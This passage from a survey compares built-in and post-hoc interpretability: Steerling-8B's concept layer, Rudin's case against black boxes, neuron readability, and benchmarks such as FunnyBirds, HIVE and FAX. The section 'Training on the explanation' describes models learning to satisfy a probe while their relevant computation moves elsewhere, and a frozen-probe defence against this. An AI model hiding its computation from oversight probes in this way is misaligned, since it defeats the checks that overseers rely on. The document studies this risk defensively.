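The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to Guide Labs' figure of about 10%. That average combines very different results. LLaDA, the most similar model because it is also a diffusion model, scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4.

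These gaps do not measure how much the concept layer reduces performance either, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had causes other than the concept layer. During pretraining, the share of masked tokens rose until most of the text was missing, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Using a wider mix of masking levels and better data in mid-training raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

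### Steering with concept vectors

A forum post with the same title as Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. The post warns that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Steering experiments partly address this concern.

Guide Labs steers the model toward a concept by adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers below the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each generated text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

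| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but made the writing worse. Before mid-training, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues think this happened because the model had never been trained with concept vectors added. They therefore included short phases in mid-training that added these vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words associated with it. In a separate experiment, these phases improved steering without a clear loss on other benchmarks.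 Even so, the steered model's combined score only matched what a simple prompt had achieved before mid-training.

The results show that the concept vectors can change what the model writes, and that training can strengthen this effect. The results are weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts when nobody is steering it. Adding a large vector to the hidden state differs from changing a concept's activation, and the comparison did not include random vectors of the same strength.

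To suppress a concept, Guide Labs' software pushes the hidden states in the direction opposite the concept's vector and lowers the scores of tokens that have a positive dot product with that vector. The score adjustment skips tokens with a negative dot product because subtracting the concept's contribution would raise their scores. For a concept about academic publishing, subtracting it from all tokens promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

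### What a user can trace

Steerling-8B can attribute an output to concepts, words in the input and training texts, but the evidence differs for each. The attribution to concepts is an exact arithmetic breakdown, though it includes unnamed concepts and a residual.

For input words, the model uses integrated gradients with the mask token, which it saw in training, as the baseline. But this method also runs the model on blends of the mask and the real word, such as half of each. Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on the states along this path, but the training they describe used only whole masks and whole words. They also define a word's importance as the drop in the score when a mask replaces it. Integrated gradients can give a different number, as it did for the function min(1, x₁ + x₂).

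The software retrieves training texts by searching the 11 billion labeled chunks for those most similar to the output. Guide Labs described these in its announcement as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the texts are similar to the output, not that they influenced it. The search index contains embeddings from a separate text encoder, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal vectors into that encoder's space. A retrieved text may therefore be close to the output in that space but not in Steerling-8B's own representation.

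None of these methods explains the 32 transformer layers that compute the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend to "every neuron or attention head". In the earlier example, a user can see that "criminal law" added 1.8 to the score for "court", but not how the model computed that concept's activation from the text. Ismail and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a concept's activation to estimate which input words raised it, but this does not show how the layers turned those words into the activation.

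## The argument for building transparency in, premise by premise

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made an influential case for interpretable design. A black box, in this argument, is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that comes from a separate model must differ from the original somewhere. If it matched everywhere, one could use the explanation and discard the original.
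2. Users cannot tell where it differs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so users cannot rely on any of them.
3. For many problems, there is an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
4. High-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

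### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

The first premise fits the kind of explanation that Rudin defines, which is a second model that imitates the original. But many post-hoc methods report a fact about the model instead of imitating it, and such an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. In the two-number encoder, whose output layer computes 2s, the statement "changing the topic never changes the score" is true for every input, although it leaves out what the score does depend on. An occlusion score can likewise be exactly right about the effect of one deletion.

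Rudin partly accepts this, writing that many explanation methods compute useful summaries of a model's predictions and that it would be less misleading to call them "trends". But a partial explanation can still omit too much to be useful. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph's saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly mark the important pixels, but a reader can't learn from them why the network preferred one label.

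The second premise is also too broad. Software can run the imitation and the original on the same case and compare their outputs, so users can find out which tenth of cases the two disagree on. This check cannot detect an imitation that reaches the same output as the original for a different reason.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, which such models usually use, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear approximation could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS ignores it. Changing only the recorded race and rerunning COMPAS would test this, but outsiders can't because the model is secret. According to Rudin,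 its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it, so this case supports disclosure at least as much as a new design.

Some of Rudin's other reasons for simple models do not depend on whether explanations are accurate. One is that more inputs create more chances for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Another is that a judge who can read a model can see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and allow for it.

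### Whether a simple model can be as accurate

The third premise rests on the Rashomon set, which contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. If F is a class of models, L is the loss and f* is the best model in the class, the set is:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* why a large Rashomon set, the set of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one, probably contains a simple model. If every model in the class is within a distance δ of some simple model, then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

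Suppose each model is a point on a line and the simple models are the whole numbers, so δ is 0.5. If the good models are those from 3.2 to 5.9, two separate intervals of length 1 fit inside the set, which guarantees that it contains at least two simple models (here, 4 and 5). If the good models run only from 3.2 to 3.4, no interval of length 1 fits, so there is no such guarantee, and in this case none of the good models is simple.

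*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which one can prove, before searching, that a simple, accurate model exists. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason why Rashomon sets are often large. When outcomes are partly random, complex models overfit more easily, so analysts turn to simpler classes. A larger share of the models in those classes are good. The paper measured this share on 19 datasets and found that it fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

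The scoring company FICO released a dataset with 23 variables about people's credit histories for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues found that interpretable models predicted defaults on this dataset about as accurately as a neural network. An eight-layer network reached 72.2% accuracy and an interpretable additive model 73.8%, a difference within the variation between test sets. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%.

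Even if a simple model exists, finding it may require a hard computational search and help from experts in the field. Rudin considers this effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because the harm from a flawed model would outweigh it.

### From tables to text and images

Rudin (2018) claimed that interpretable models match the accuracy of complex ones mainly on structured data with meaningful variables, and noted that the choice of algorithm matters more for pixels and sound. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from the rest. In a noisy problem, the same input can have different outcomes, as when two people with identical credit records behave differently. In other problems, the input determines the outcome, so a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin places vision and language in the second group and agrees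 that extremely complex networks dominate both. The argument from noise therefore gives no reason to expect that a simple model can recognize birds from pixels.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. Predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's definition, since a sentence can continue in many ways, yet large networks do it much better than simple models. The assumption that every complex model has a simple one that approximates it is more likely to fail. A short rule about debts and late payments can approximate a large credit model, but one about individual pixels or letters probably can't approximate a large encoder.

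For images, Rudin recommends networks that classify by comparing parts, such as ProtoPNet. This is a weaker kind of interpretability than a seven-leaf tree has, because an opaque network still determines which parts are similar. A concept bottleneck also relies on an opaque network, the encoder, to estimate the 112 bird concepts. The label layer then works with a table of named variables, so the evidence from credit data is relevant to that layer but much less so to the encoder.

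Some interpretable designs for images and text are as accurate as ordinary networks, as Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks were on X-rays, but others are considerably less accurate, as question-based embeddings are in retrieval. Where there is a real loss, the third premise fails. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review, objects that intrinsically explainable methods cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. This is a good objection to banning black boxes from medicine, but Rudin's proposed rule would allow one whenever no interpretable model performed as well.

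### Equally accurate models that disagree

A large Rashomon set is also a problem for interpretable models, because equally accurate models can have conflicting explanations. Rudin and colleagues measured how much different credit models rely on each variable by shuffling its values among applicants and dividing the new loss by the old one. A value of 1.18 means shuffling raised the loss by 18%, and 1.00 means it had no effect.

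| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Use of revolving credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each model relies most on a different one of these three variables, even though all of them were given the same 23 named variables. Fixing a list of concepts in advance therefore does not remove the conflict, but it does ensure that the explanations use the same vocabulary. Explanations from two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts may not share one.

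The conflict remains because models can make identical predictions using different variables. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are three such models. An explanation of which variable matters can be correct for each model. Problems arise when someone treats one of these explanations as an account of what causes defaults, or when the reasons given to a rejected applicant depend on which model the lender happened to choose.

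The choice of variables can also change what each one appears to show. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate vaccination with either higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy and weakened immunity. If people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, a model without those variables can make the vaccine look harmful. The model would use its weight for vaccination to compute its predictions, but that weight would still mislead a reader about the vaccine's effect.

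Rudin considers the variety of good models an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. For some simple classes of model, software can now list all the good ones. One such list contains the 1,365 best sparse decision trees for a dataset about repeat arrests, and users can search it for trees that meet a fairness requirement. But the same freedom would let a lender choose the model whose reasons look best. The listing algorithms that Rudin and colleagues describe cover sparse trees, additive models and scoring systems, so experts cannot use them to choose among neural encoders.

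### Part of the computation, but not understood

Rudin's argument also assumes that people can understand a model if its explanation is part of its computation. Lipton distinguishes two things this could mean. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

A person can calculate a model's score without understanding it. For a linear classifier on a 3,072-number embedding, multiplying each coordinate by its weight accounts exactly for the score, but the coordinates have no stated meaning, so the reader can't tell what the score is based on. CQG-MBQA's coordinates have meanings, but two texts usually share too many "yes" answers for a person to consider together. Lipton concludes that very large linear models, long rule lists and deep decision trees can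 be less transparent than a small neural network. A linear model also often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network's accuracy, and these are harder to explain than the raw inputs.

Rudin's standard is also strict. The 2018 paper says that people can handle about seven items at once, and the 2025 paper describes simple models as fitting on an index card or a sheet of paper. The seven-leaf credit tree meets this standard, but Steerling-8B does not, because it can have up to 160 active concepts at each position. Yet *No silver bullet* notes that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and a regulator would need one to enforce Rudin's proposed rule.

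A large model's decisions can sometimes be explained briefly. Rudin describes a loan model with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. To explain a refusal, the lender needs to cite only one condition that the applicant meets. That condition is a true and sufficient reason, but if she also meets another, correcting the first will not get her the loan.

### The view that trained networks are already readable

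The argument for interpretable design is weaker if ordinary networks are easier to read than researchers thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they are, presenting this as a working hypothesis about individual neurons.

Researchers had taken superposition seriously partly because of neurons in the image network InceptionV1, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped find some of this evidence, now thinks the field misread it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead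 of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands step by step to cover related inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these neuron halves had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single role.

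*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialist subnetworks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. The paper reports that some neurons have unrelated functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

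Making each neuron readable would not make the whole network readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No one could follow that many neurons even if each had a clear meaning, which is Lipton's objection on a much larger scale.

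The findings also concern neurons, not the coordinates of an embedding. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it. A text embedding typically comes from the final version of that vector, so it could remain uninterpretable even if the neurons that produced it are free of superposition.

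Neurons fit awkwardly into the division between post-hoc and by-design methods. They are part of the computation, so changing one can change the output, but people name them after training and have to test whether the names are accurate. They can be useful without a special design. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

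### Training on the explanation

Building interpretability into training creates a risk that purely post-hoc methods avoid. If training rewards a model for satisfying an explanation method, the model may learn to do so while the relevant computation moves elsewhere. In Jiang's example, an embedding stores the same value twice, and penalizing a probe that reads the first copy can push that copy to zero while the model keeps using the second. Leakage in concept bottlenecks is a similar failure.

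The risk also limits what a good score proves. Steerling-8B was trained directly to minimize its concept loss and independence loss, two of the four measures that Madsen and colleagues use to assess its interpretability. Low values show that training met these targets, but a test not used in training would give stronger evidence that the concepts match their names.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends using interpretability tools in training, but concedes that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. To reduce a language model's false statements, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. Training can then change the model's text, but not the internal representation the probe reads. According to the essay, this worked through billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect false statements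 when applied to the trained model. Goodfire published the work in February 2026 as *Features as Rewards*.

Freezing the copy prevents the model from hiding information from the probe by rearranging its activations. But the frozen probe could still score false text as true, so someone has to check the statements independently.

Goodfire's broader plan is to choose what a model learns from each example. A worked math problem in pirate slang teaches both math and pirate slang. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting weight update into labeled parts, aiming to keep the math and drop the slang. Deleting the "pirate" direction from the update fails because the model learns the slang another way. The essay reports that other methods have so far avoided this problem, and it calls the principle behind them "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the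 updates). All of these methods need correct labels, and none can filter out a lesson that the autoencoder fails to isolate.

Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. It describes this as hypothetical and acknowledges that the tools may share a weakness, since the most successful ones so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent features. The essay's example is superposition, which Cammarata, also at Goodfire, now disputes as an account of neurons.

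## Experiments that compare the two approaches

Few experiments score built-in and post-hoc explanations with the same test, and most of those use image classifiers. Some interpretable-by-design models score better than post-hoc methods, while others score badly. The results are hard to interpret because the two kinds of explanation usually describe different models. Experiments with people raise the separate question of whether someone can use an accurate explanation of the model.

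### Removing parts from artificial birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built an early benchmark, *FunnyBirds*, from computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species has its own combination of these parts. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, and the drop in a classifier's score for the species shows how much the beak mattered. Hesse and colleagues also trained the classifiers on incomplete birds by randomly removing parts in half of the training images.

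They compared different kinds of explanation by converting each one into an importance for every part. For a heat map, this is the sum of the scores inside the part. For ProtoPNet, it depends on the similarity and weight of the prototypes whose matching patches cover the part. They then computed three scores from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is high if the parts that the explanation marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, if removing them changes it, and if the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
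- Correctness is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the importance of each part and the drop in score when that part is missing. A score of 0.5 means no correlation.
- Contrastivity tests whether the explanation highlights different parts when it has to explain the scores for two other species, each of which shares different parts with the bird. Guessing would give 0.5.

The table shows nine of the 24 combinations of model and method. BagNet is an interpretable-by-design network that scores small squares of the image separately and adds up the scores. RISE is a post-hoc method that masks random areas of the image and records the model's output.

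| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (designed) | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos (designed) | Modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet (designed) | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| GradCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
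| GradCAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| GradCAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| LRP for transformers | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

BagNet has the highest mean, but a post-hoc method, RISE, has the highest correctness. The B-cos network's lead of 0.01 over integrated gradients on ResNet-50 is too small to be meaningful, because the mean changed by 0.003 to 0.039 when Hesse and colleagues retrained six combinations of model and explanation method, including integrated gradients on ResNet-50.

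ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so the parts its explanations ranked highest tended to matter least. Some of this may come from the conversion, and Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different types of explanation. In a more direct check, only 510 of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet matched to prototypes showed the same body part as the prototype, and 26.3% contained no body part.

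### The same test on photographs

Photographs have no removable parts, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches. They first fine-tuned every network on a mixture of whole images and images with one patch missing. They then deleted one patch at a time and measured the drop in the network's score for the correct class. They scored each explanation by the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch.

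| Explanation | Network | Score | Network's accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (designed) | BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 68.4% |
| B-cos (designed) | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 75.8% |
| Integrated gradients, best version | ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 76.9% |
| GradCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 | 76.9% |

Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods hardly changed when they filled the deleted patches with random or blurred pixels instead of a constant value, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Deletion tests can be less stable without the fine-tuning that Hesse and colleagues used. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, and their ranking depended heavily on which pixels replaced the deleted ones.

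Both designed networks beat every post-hoc method in the comparison, but occlusion, a very simple post-hoc method, would have beaten them. With the same 16 patches, it would score a perfect 1 on any network, because its attributions are exactly the drops that the test measures, and it needs only 17 runs of the network per image. The test therefore shows which methods predict the effect of deleting one patch without deleting it, but provides little evidence about other changes to the image.

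### A better explanation or an easier model

BagNet's high score may be due more to the network's structure than to the explanation. BagNet adds up separate scores for small square patches of the image, so deleting a patch mostly just removes that patch's share of the total. A list of patch scores therefore describes almost completely how the network combines its evidence. No such list can be as accurate for a network whose patches interact.

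The same Shapley values can pass or fail a single-removal test depending on the function being explained. For the earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), Shapley values give each input 0.5, but removing x₁ alone has no effect, so the scores fail the test. For g(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with the same input and baseline, each input also gets 0.5, and removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.5, so the scores pass.

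The benchmarks contain direct evidence of this confound. On FunnyBirds, GradCAM's mean ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 depending on the network, a larger difference than that between BagNet and integrated gradients on any of the three ordinary networks. On ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues found that most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as they made ResNets deeper and rose when they removed normalization layers and biases. The best available explanation tended to score lower on more accurate networks. BagNet fits this pattern, as it is 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50.

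A designed model may still be worth choosing because it is easier to explain. If it is accurate enough for the task, the user benefits whatever the reason for the higher score. The result supports using that model, but it doesn't show that post-hoc methods would explain the same model badly.

The confound disappears when both explanations describe the same model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) makes this comparison for rule-based models on three credit datasets. It treats each explanation as a rule and checks whether that rule also covers cases the model rejects. The false positive rate was 0 for explanations made from the model's own rules, and 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% for LIME. The zeros follow from the design, since a rule the model uses to give a positive answer cannot cover a case the model rejects.

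### Comparisons on text

The closest comparison for text encoders is in *B-cos LM*, where Wang and colleagues applied post-hoc methods to both an ordinary BERT classifier and a B-cos version. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over deletions of 10% to 90% of the tokens.

| Explanation | Classifier | News topics | Movie reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Ordinary BERT | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
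| LIME | B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| Shapley sampling | Ordinary BERT | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Shapley sampling | B-cos BERT | 15.9 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| DecompX | Ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| B-cos (designed) | B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

Changing the classifier raised LIME's scores by 13 to 19 points and lowered Shapley sampling's by 5 to 28. These shifts are similar in size to the differences between the two approaches. On average, the B-cos explanations scored 14.6 points higher than the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT, but only 8.7 points higher than the best one on the B-cos classifier. Even the smaller figure may overstate the advantage, because Wang and colleagues did not report results on the B-cos classifier for DecompX, one of the strongest post-hoc methods.

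Comprehensiveness also depends on how confident a classifier is, since it measures a drop in probability. For that reason, Hesse and colleagues consider tests of this kind unsuitable for comparing different models. Wang and colleagues also used a test that deletes nothing, which avoids any distortion from masking tokens. They joined passages from different classes into one text and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on its own passage. B-cos explanations were clearly better than the best post-hoc results on ordinary BERT only on hate speech (77.6% against 67.2%). They were slightly worse on movie reviews (70.3% against 71.3%) and scored 87.9% against 84.5% on the remaining dataset.

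B-cos explanations were also much faster to compute. Explaining 100 movie reviews took 0.08 seconds with B-cos and between 0.76 and 67 seconds with four post-hoc methods on ordinary BERT.

Comparisons are scarcer for embeddings used in search. Opitz and colleagues noted in 2025 that experiments had compared question-based embeddings mainly with simple baselines, such as word counts. Later results for anchor texts and hierarchical questions include dense encoders, but they compare task performance, not the accuracy of explanations. Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with other language models on general benchmarks. A direct comparison would use the same pairs of texts for both approaches, explaining a designed encoder's similarity scores through its named dimensions and a dense encoder's through BiLRP or integrated Jacobians. It would then test which explanation better predicts how its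 encoder's score changes when someone edits the texts.

### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be of little use to its reader. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested usefulness in 19 online experiments with 50 participants each. It compared GradCAM with three interpretable-by-design models: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each step whether the image contains a certain prototype. Most experiments used photographs of birds, whose species few people can identify, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

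In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the species they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct species picked from four |
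|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (designed) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (designed) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (designed) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Participants using GradCAM accepted correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 18 points for BagNet and 20 for ProtoPNet. But GradCAM was by far the most helpful when participants had to choose among four species. Even so, when the model's prediction was wrong, GradCAM users found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

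BagNet is the clearest example of how a more faithful explanation can be less useful. It predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so a reader who could add up the colors would always know the model's answer. For photographs that the model classified correctly, participants identified which of the four species it had predicted 50.4% of the time with BagNet and 69.2% with GradCAM. The heat maps for BagNet's top few classes look alike to people, even though the differences between them determine the prediction.

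Participants rated how similar the prototype models' matched patches looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's either.

These experiments lacked a group without explanations, because with the species names hidden such a group would have had nothing to go on. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Kim, Meister and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations considerably. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how such models work. It also argues that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The low results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore be partly due to how the explanations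 were presented.

Wang and colleagues ran a newer but smaller study for *B-cos LM*. Five students in computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 texts for which the B-cos and ordinary classifiers had predicted the same label. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods, and agreed more with the B-cos explanations. Both differences were statistically significant. The ratings measure plausibility but, unlike the HIVE tasks, do not show whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

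### What a fair comparison would require

A fair experiment would use the same task and training data for both approaches, and models with similar accuracy. It would also apply the post-hoc methods to both models, as Wang and colleagues did. The value of the built-in explanation is then measured by how much it outscores the post-hoc methods on the interpretable model. The change in a post-hoc method's score from one model to the other measures the effect of the model itself. If the interpretable design lowers accuracy, the experimenter could compare that model with ordinary models of several sizes to see whether a weaker ordinary model is just as easy to explain.

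Both explanations must also be tested on the same question, such as how much the score will change if a given word changes. Shanklin and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders, so the experimenter should decide in advance how to turn each explanation into a prediction and how to score it. Both models should have had similar training on the kind of change being tested, which would satisfy the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set without favoring either approach.

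The changes used to test an explanation should differ from those used to produce it. In the earlier example, "an excellent, superb film", occlusion gives each adjective a score of 0, which is right for deleting one of them but misses the drop from deleting both. Shapley values give each adjective 0.2, which accounts for the drop from deleting both but wrongly implies a drop from deleting only one. A mixture of held-out changes would expose both errors.

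Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, provide a way to create such changes for concepts in text. They first specify how concepts influence one another, for example how a job applicant's background affects their experience. A language model then writes a text from the concept values. To change a concept, the software gives it a new value, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has the language model write the text again with everything else held fixed. The concept's true effect on the classifier is:

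effect = f(new text) − f(original text)

An explanation scores well if its numbers are close to these effects, or at least put them in the right order. If more education raises the probability of "qualified" by 0.10 and more experience raises it by 0.15, an explanation that gives them 0.3 and 0.5 gets both sizes wrong but the order right. Toker and colleagues score the order separately because many methods produce numbers on arbitrary scales.

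One study tested explanations of five models on three tasks: detecting diseases, screening job applications and predicting workplace violence. The best methods overall estimated a concept's effect on a model's prediction by finding similar texts in which the concept had a different value. They measured similarity using the internal representations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. Even these methods left considerable room for improvement. The texts are artificial, so good results on them may not carry over to real documents. The same procedure could still be used to compare a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier by making identical changes to the texts given to each.

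Such an experiment also needs a control condition in which the person or language model predicts the classifier's behavior without an explanation, because general knowledge may be enough to guess it.

### Post-hoc proposals tested on the model

Post-hoc methods can also supply hypotheses to test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes FAX, a system in which a language model uses attribution and other tools to draft an explanation of another model's decision. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the explained model on altered inputs. It keeps claims that the results support, removes or rewrites those that the results contradict, and leaves out the rest or marks them as uncertain.

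Researchers tested FAX on three programs trained with different rewards to play Crafter, a survival game. One looked for diamonds, one collected items and one avoided attacking monsters. A draft explanation might be that the program made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. To check this, FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, FAX rejects the explanation.

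To score an explanation, the experimenters had another language model read it and write five predictions of what the program would do in altered states. They then ran the program, and the score is the share of these predictions that were correct. The table shows averages over 41 questions.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
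| Draft based on tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised by general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model's explanations all read well, but they became much more accurate only when their claims were tested. When Kim, Mun and colleagues started from identical drafts, FAX, which tests the claims, scored 0.22 higher than general reflection (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28).

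Results on medical, criminal justice and credit data show why a control without explanations is necessary. A language model without access to the classifier produced explanations that scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for chance. It could apparently guess the classifiers' behavior from what it knew about these fields. Kim, Mun and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, so that such knowledge was a poorer guide to its behavior. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table and 0.68 according to their text.

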